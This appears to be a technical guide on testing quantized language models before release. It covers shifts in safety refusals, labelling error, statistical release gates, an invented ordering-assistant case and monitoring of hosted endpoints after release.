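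The evidence is consistent with compression shifting refusals in a direction that varies between compressed files but is fixed for each one. The average effect over many files may be small, but a team ships only one. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen's refusal rate but not the one in Llama's. Q4_K_M didn't significantly shift either model's rate, but it changed the label on 15.8% of the prompts for one model and 11.5% for the other.

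### The internal direction behind refusals

Earlier work found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for such a direction in compressed versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and found one in every version. Adding it to the activations made the compressed models refuse harmless requests, which confirms that it still controls refusals.

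Quantization left the refusal direction at the same layer and token position, while pruning moved it in four of five cases. Chhabra and Khalili link this movement to lost safety, but their results support the link only weakly. One pruned version of Llama 3 whose direction stayed in place lost more safety than another whose direction moved. Chhabra and Khalili also identified refusals by matching phrases, a method with serious faults.

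Kadadekar found that the refusal direction stayed almost the same (a cosine similarity above 0.97) in all the AWQ and GPTQ files tested, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Examining a model's internals may help explain a shift in refusals, but it can't replace testing the replies.

### Refusals that change between runs

Some refusals change without compression. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four uncompressed models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each request ran with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled the replies as refusals, partial answers or full answers. Depending on the model, the label varied across seeds for 5 to 12% of the requests under greedy decoding, and for 13 to 24% at temperature 1.0.

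Much of this instability came from requests where the policy is unclear. Of 112 requests about copyrighted text, 89% had unstable labels, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A test set with many copyright requests will therefore produce many flips even if the weights do not change.

The noise floor can account for most of the flips in a comparison. In Kaya's stress test with sampling, two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of the prompts, and the original and its 4-bit version disagreed on 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%. Neither difference was clearly larger than chance would produce.

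Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt. Three runs are reasonable for finding a model's usual decision but too few for finding rare answers. If a model answers a harmful request 2% of the time, three runs have a 6% chance of showing it, and 100 runs have an 87% chance. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) used 100 samples per prompt and found failures that three or fewer could not reliably reveal. The temperature should match production, because a model that refuses a request under greedy decoding may answer it at a high temperature, as *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) points out.

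### How labelling errors look like flips

Phrase matching is the way to label replies that takes the least compute. A program searches for wording such as "I cannot" and counts every reply without it as an answer. It misses refusals that use other wording, and it counts a reply as a refusal even when the reply apologises and then helps. In Kadadekar's tests of a 4-bit Mistral-7B, phrase matching and a model judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart.

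Compression can make phrase matching less accurate. In the same study, files with larger refusal losses also began their refusals in more varied ways. A phrase list that suits the original model may miss the compressed model's new wording, so some refusals are wrongly counted as lost. This likely happened with one 3-bit file, which had a reported loss of 13.6 points, even though no file in that format changed by more than 8.2 points according to the model judge.

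Model judges take the whole reply as input, but they still misclassify some replies. Xu and colleagues used the WildGuard classifier, which agreed with human labels on 94% of 200 replies. If WildGuard misclassified 6% of replies independently, it would create false flips on 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 11.3% of prompts, almost as many as the 12.2% found for Mistral-7B. The real rate of false flips must be much lower, because an 8-bit cache produced flips on only 2.5% of the same prompts. A judge probably tends to repeat its error when two replies are similar.

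A judge can also label identical replies differently. Larsen found 154 prompts on which one model had given the same reply, character for character, five times. The judge labelled nine of these sets inconsistently. Running the judge at temperature zero should reduce this inconsistency.

The rule for counting partial answers should be set before the run because it affects how many prompts appear to flip between answer and refusal. Across Larsen's four models and all temperatures, 17.8% of prompts flipped when partial answers counted as answers, and 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

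Replies cut off by the token cap are also hard to judge. In Kaya's stress test, 85% of the 4-bit Qwen's replies reached the 128-token cap, many of them just as the model had begun to comply. The judge found harmful content in 21.1% of the replies from the two Qwen versions, compared with 38.3% in the human labels. The 4-bit shift estimated from the human labels was 19.4 points, three times the judge's estimate, though its 95% interval ran from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya was the only human labeller, so a second reader might have labelled some replies differently.

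A separate label for incoherent replies avoids the false flips created by counting them as refusals or answers. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000. WildGuard classified this model's replies as refusals for 97.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts but only 10.0% of the harmful AdvBench requests. The model was probably broken, making these labels meaningless. Xu and colleagues told their human labellers to count garbled text as refusal, which could make a broken model look cautious.

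### One test for both directions

This test is for an invented assistant with a written policy on what it must refuse. The team runs the original model once on a pool of prompts and keeps the harmful ones the model refused and the harmless ones it answered. The team then runs the original model again, and the compressed model once, on the prompts it kept.

| Part | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
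|---|---|---|
| Prompt set | 2,000 forbidden requests that the original refused in the first run | 1,000 permitted requests that the original answered in the first run, half of them worded like forbidden ones |
| Decoding settings | Production sampling settings, instructions and cache format, with a cap that lets replies finish | The same |
| Event counted | The reply gives any of the forbidden help, even with warnings | The reply refuses all or part of the request |
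| Comparison | The original's second run | The original's second run |
| Tolerance | At most 1 percentage point more answers | At most 2 percentage points more refusals |
| Blocking result | The 95% upper limit on the increase is 1 point or more | The 95% upper limit on the increase is 2 points or more |

Testing only prompts that the original model refused in its first run prevents new refusals on other prompts from hiding lost ones. The second run is needed because the original refused some of these prompts only by chance. For example, if the compressed model answers 62 of the 2,000 harmful requests, it has lost 62 refusals compared with the first run. But the original might itself answer 54 of the 2,000 in its second run. If 22 requests were answered only by the compressed model and 14 only by the original, the compressed model's answer rate is 0.4 percentage points higher, with an upper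 limit of 0.9, and it passes.

Singh's planning formula gives an 80% chance of passing each half if the two models are equally good and no more than 3.2% of the harmful prompts and 6.5% of the harmless ones flip between the second run and the compressed model. The team may need more prompts at a high temperature.

A model judge labels every reply as a refusal, a partial answer, a full answer or incoherent. Two people then read every pair of replies that the judge labeled differently, plus 100 random pairs that it labeled the same, without knowing which model wrote each reply. Their labels replace the judge's, and if they find more than a few errors among the 100 pairs, they need to read more pairs. The team reports incoherent replies separately and blocks the release if the compressed model produces clearly more of them than the original.

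The team should also run the prompts that the first run excluded, which are the harmful requests that the original model answered and the harmless ones it refused. Changes on these prompts may be improvements, so they don't block the release, but someone should read them. To check that the test on harmless prompts can fail, the team can instruct the compressed model to decline every request. To check the test on harmful prompts, it can replace the compressed model's replies with stored ones from a model known to refuse less.

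## Combining the tests into a release decision

A release gate is a fixed set of tests and limits that a compressed model must pass before it goes into use. It settles beforehand how to decide whether a model can ship when the results are mixed, for example when the model passes the refusal tests but fails on tool calls.

### From cheap checks to costly ones

A team should run the cheapest checks first, because a serious fault that turns up in the first minutes saves hours of computing.

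| Step | What the team does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Configuration | Compares token IDs, templates, end tokens and sampling settings | Minutes of an engineer's time |
| 2. Distance from the original | Runs both models over stored conversations and counts changed top tokens | One pass over existing text |
| 3. Short behavioural tests | Checks tool choice, arguments, schemas and refusals | Thousands of short replies |
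| 4. Long outputs | Checks reports and reasoning under a generous cap | Thousands of tokens per reply |
| 5. Full agent tasks | Runs whole tasks against simulated users and tools | Many calls per task, and several runs |

Kübler and colleagues ran a 4-bit Llama 3.3 70B in vLLM on 20,282 benchmark questions, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 17.7%. The loss was much smaller in a spot check on another engine, which suggested a bug in vLLM. A few dozen questions would have been enough to reveal a drop that large.

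The distance step has no pass mark, but it helps to catch a faulty file and to pick out conversations worth reading.

Kimi published a real battery of tests, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its K2.6 model in 2026. It checks whether other companies' services run Kimi models correctly, and it has six parts:

| Part | What it should catch |
|---|---|
| Preliminary checks (all must pass first) | Services that don't enforce settings such as temperature and top-p |
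| OCRBench | Broken image input, in a test of about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Faults in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Attention-cache bugs and quantization damage that short benchmarks miss |
| Tool calls | Wrong decisions about calling a tool, and arguments that break the schema |
| SWE-Bench | Faults that appear in complete programming tasks |

The whole workflow took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. The AIME part alone requires 960 solutions of up to 98,304 tokens each, because the model attempts each of 30 problems 32 times.

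The battery doesn't test refusals, and Kimi hasn't published the SWE-Bench part because it depends on a sandbox. Anyone who uses the battery to judge a compressed model therefore needs to add refusal tests and agent tasks from their own product.

MLCommons (2026), the industry group behind the MLPerf speed benchmarks, uses a smaller gate. A submission that runs gpt-oss-120b must reach fixed scores on three benchmarks, including 82.92% on AIME 2024. Its average output length in the speed test must also stay within 10% of the reference. The length check takes little extra work and can reveal changes that accuracy scores miss, but replies that stop early and replies that run too long can offset each other in the average.

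### Hard limits and tolerances

A hard limit applies to the compressed model regardless of how the original behaves, while a tolerance caps how much worse the compressed model may be than the original. The choice between them depends on what happens after an error.

An action that nobody can undo, such as charging a customer who hasn't agreed to buy anything, needs a hard limit. Errors that the program can catch and retry usually need only a tolerance.

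Costs can help set the tolerance. Suppose a shop's assistant takes 20,000 orders a month, and each wrong order costs $15 to fix. One extra percentage point of wrong orders means 200 more a month, or $3,000. If compression saves $4,000 a month, a 1.3-point increase would cancel the saving, so 1 point is about as much as the shop can accept. If a clerk reviews every order and catches nine in ten of the wrong ones, the same one-point increase costs about $300 plus the clerk's time, and the shop can accept more. An extra 200 invalid calls that the program retries would cost almost nothing.

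*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a company's internal marketing assistant. The gate promotes a build that meets all five of its limits and rejects one that falls below 70% of any limit. An engineer decides on any build in between. In 38 runs, the gate rejected two builds because too few answers cited their sources. Without the limit on citations, it would have promoted both.

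The gate's fixed limits can also miss regressions. The gate requires a task success rate of 80%, but earlier builds had reached 92 to 95%, so a new build could lose 12 points and still pass. Maiorano left this margin partly because the team kept adding harder questions. Running the old and new builds on the same questions would have made the margin unnecessary.

### Many tests, one decision

Suppose a team runs 20 independent tests and blocks the release if any of them shows a significant loss at the 5% level. If the compressed model is exactly as good as the original, this rule would still block it about 64% of the time, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

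The usual correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each test then needs a *p*-value below 0.0025, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5% but makes real damage harder to detect. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine the tests instead. One pools all the breaks and repairs, another compares the worst result with results simulated under chance, and the third, Fisher's method, combines the *p*-values. Pooling is a poor choice for separate behaviours because improvements in JSON could cancel out extra refusals.

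Even with the right correction, a statistically significant loss may be too small to matter. One 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.11 points over 25,282 questions, yet the test of the worst result gave a *p*-value of 0.014. A significant difference is a good reason to read some outputs, but it shouldn't block a release by itself.

Non-inferiority tests, which a model passes only if there is enough evidence that its loss is below the tolerance, have the opposite problem: when every test must pass, good models often fail. If each of ten independent tests has a 90% chance of passing a good model, the model passes all ten only 35% of the time. With an 80% chance each, which is what the planning formula in the earlier sections provides, that falls to 11%. The 5% level needs no correction when every test must pass, because a model that is worse than the tolerance on even one behaviour has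 at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the remedy Spotify uses for changes to its product. To keep the probability of wrongly rejecting a good model to at most *β* across *G* tests, each test can have a probability of at most *β*/*G* of wrongly rejecting it. With ten tests, a good model needs a 98% chance of passing each one to guarantee at least an 80% chance of passing them all. Raising the chance for each test from 80% to 98% takes about 2.2 times as many prompts. The guarantee holds even if the tests are related. A team can also reduce the number of blocking tests by keeping only those whose failure would change its decision.

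Spotify also blocks a change when any measure is significantly worse. That rule would be too strict for a compressed model, because the team has already decided to accept a small loss in exchange for lower costs. Spotify's requirement that at least one measure improve is more useful here. If each token costs 30% less but replies become 16% longer, each reply costs only 19% less.

The release gate also needs testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a version of the model that generates text faster without changing the probabilities. Any difference beyond chance must therefore come from a fault in the experiment, and this check exposed two such faults during development. A simpler check is to run the original model again and put the results through the gate as if they came from a compressed model.

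### A constructed case: the ordering assistant

Everything in this case is invented. The shop above wants to replace its ordering assistant with a 4-bit version. The assistant answers questions, looks up products and places orders. The program retries a tool call once if the arguments are invalid. On 1,000 questions about products, accuracy falls from 91.2% to 90.8%.

The table counts failures. A test with a tolerance passes if the 95% upper limit on the increase in failures is below the tolerance. It fails if the 95% lower limit is above the tolerance, and anything else is inconclusive. A failed or inconclusive test blocks the release.

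| Failure counted | Prompts | Original, 4-bit | Breaks, repairs | Increase in points (limits) | Allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer about a product | 1,000 | 88, 92 | 31, 27 | 0.4 (−0.9 to 1.7) | 2 points more | Pass |
| Order placed before the customer agrees | 3,000 | 0, 0 | | | None (hard limit) | Pass |
| No call where one is due | 1,600 | 40, 52 | 34, 22 | 0.8 (0.0 to 1.5) | 2 points more | Pass |
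| Wrong or unlisted tool | 1,600 | 14, 17 | 10, 7 | 0.2 (−0.2 to 0.6) | 1 point more | Pass |
| Arguments break the schema | 1,600 | 22, 75 | 60, 7 | 3.3 (2.5 to 4.1) | 2 points more | Fail |
| Wrong product or quantity | 1,600 | 48, 58 | 31, 21 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.4) | 1 point more | Inconclusive |
| Forbidden request answered | 2,000 | 12, 16 | 12, 8 | 0.2 (−0.2 to 0.6) | 1 point more | Pass |
| Permitted request refused | 1,000 | 15, 21 | 14, 8 | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) | 2 points more | Pass |
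| Order summary stops early | 1,000 | 0, 1 | | | At most 4 (hard limit) | Pass |
| Reply runs on | 1,250 | 9, 14 | 9, 4 | 0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | 1 point more | Pass |
| Task not completed in all three runs | 800 | 176, 181 | 38, 33 | 0.6 (−1.1 to 2.4) | 3 points more | Pass |

If the team had checked only accuracy, it would have released this model. In most of the new schema failures, the model put the quantity in quotation marks, as in `"12"`. The team could have stopped after the short tests, but it ran the rest because the best repair depends on whether anything else is broken.

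### Choosing a repair

More data can settle only the inconclusive test. If the two models are equally good at choosing products and quantities, about 2,000 new conversations would give an 80% chance of showing it. If the true loss is the 0.6 points in the table, the team would need about 14,000.

Constrained decoding would remove the schema failures without a new model file, but *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that it can suppress tool calls. Some replies then fit the schema but leave the key fields empty, and others contain made-up information that the model should have looked up. The team therefore has to repeat the tool-call tests with the constraint on.

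A repair prompt worked well for the 4-bit Gemma model in the study by Jang and colleagues, but it does not correct an order that is valid but has the wrong quantity.

Keeping some layers at higher precision may help with both faults, because some layers tolerate quantization much better than others. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the output layer accounted for nearly half of the model's estimated sensitivity to 4-bit weights, while the expert layers were fairly robust. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a way to rank layers in search models by quantizing one layer at a time, measuring how much the gap between the top two results changes over 128 queries, and dividing by the number of weights in the layer. The layers with the highest values get more bits. For the ordering assistant, the team could instead measure the margin between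 the digit and the quotation mark.

The shop could also let the 4-bit model answer product questions and leave orders to the original, if its software can separate the two reliably. Quantization can harm some tasks more than others. Kaplan found that 3-bit quantization of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model lowered quality by 0.1 points on a seven-point scale for arithmetic word problems, but by 1.1 points for multi-step maths. The shop can also reject the 4-bit model and keep the original for everything.

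The team tries constrained decoding first, with the constraint on for both models. The schema failures disappear, but the test of products and quantities now fails. The mask blocks the quotation mark, and the model often writes a wrong number in its place. The team then builds a second file that keeps the output layer at 16 bits and the attention layers at 8. Because the weights have changed, it repeats every test on fresh prompts, and this time all of them pass. These are the results for wrong products or quantities:

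| Version | Fresh conversations | Original, compressed | Breaks, repairs | Increase in points (limits) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1,600 | 48, 58 | 31, 21 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.4) | Inconclusive |
| 4-bit, constrained | 4,000 | 119, 183 | 110, 46 | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.1) | Fail |
| Mixed precision, constrained | 4,000 | 122, 130 | 54, 46 | 0.2 (−0.2 to 0.6) | Pass |

The shop can release the mixed-precision version if it still saves enough money. Testing on fresh prompts matters because the team chose its repairs after studying the earlier failures, so a good result on the same conversations might not carry over to new ones.

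Repeated attempts also give a bad model more chances to pass. If three versions are all exactly as bad as the tolerance allows, and each is tested at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is up to 14%. The team should limit the number of attempts in advance, or test each of three attempts at the 1.7% level.

### Monitoring after release

After a model passes the gate, an engine update or new hardware can still alter its outputs. A hosting company may also switch to a cheaper version without announcing it.

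*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes software that detects such changes by sending a service 800 short requests every few hours. The software converts the replies into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and compares their distribution with that of an earlier set. Because testing every hour at the 5% level would raise about one false alarm a day, it accumulates evidence over successive checks before reporting a change. When the researchers replaced a 16-bit Qwen2.5-14B with an 8-bit version, the software detected the change at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's service for a Kimi K2 model reported a change, while checks of Moonshot AI's own service reported none.

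Cheaper methods need only a few tokens. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which the model's first token varies between runs at temperature zero. The top two tokens are nearly tied on these prompts, so even a tiny change to the model can make it produce the same one every time. The researchers found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per service a year.

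If a service returns log-probabilities, a tester can use those directly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x" and compares the average log-probabilities of the first output token over time. The researchers found 37 suspected changes in more than four months of hourly checks on 189 services. Their controlled tests covered fine-tuning, pruning and random noise, but not quantization, so the study by Leshin and colleagues is more direct evidence that monitoring can catch a switch to lower precision.

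None of these methods shows whether a change is harmful. After an alarm, the team should repeat the configuration checks and short behavioural tests, and keep the original model ready to switch back to. The methods don't detect changes in customers' requests, so the team should also track invalid tool calls, replies cut off by the length limit, and refusals in live traffic.

### Cost, and tuning to the tests

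Such a gate can prevent a release that loses money. The 4-bit version with constrained decoding would have caused 320 extra wrong orders a month. At $15 each, these cost $4,800, more than the $4,000 that compression saves. However, a small team may not have 240 GPU-hours available, and the ordering assistant's gate needs about 10,850 single replies and 2,400 complete task runs from each model.

A team can reduce the computing these tests need. MLCommons uses only one of its three accuracy benchmarks to check speed runs, because using all three would take too much computing. Kaplan's test can measure a difference to within 0.11 points on the quality scale with 220 prompts, but needs about 1,100 to get within 0.05, so a team shouldn't run more prompts than its tolerance requires. A team choosing among several compressed files can generate the original model's replies once and compare every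 file's replies with them. A team that can run only a few hundred prompts should use them to test its hard limits and treat everything else as untested.

The other objection is that teams will tune their models to the tests. Kennedy and Kennedy connect this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Choosing the model with the best score can have this effect even if nobody intends it. Singh compared two 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on eight combinations of model and benchmark. In five, changing only the random sample of calibration text reversed which method scored higher. A team that quantizes a model ten times and keeps the file with the best score is therefore selecting partly for a lucky calibration sample.

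The best protection is a final set of prompts that the people building the model never see, used once and then replaced. Maiorano's team kept adding scenarios from real sessions, expanding its collection from 59 to 133. A dated public record also helps, because others can check whether a team loosened a tolerance or dropped an awkward test after seeing the results. Singh recommends publishing the tolerance, the paired test, the number of flips, the required sample size and the outputs for every prompt.
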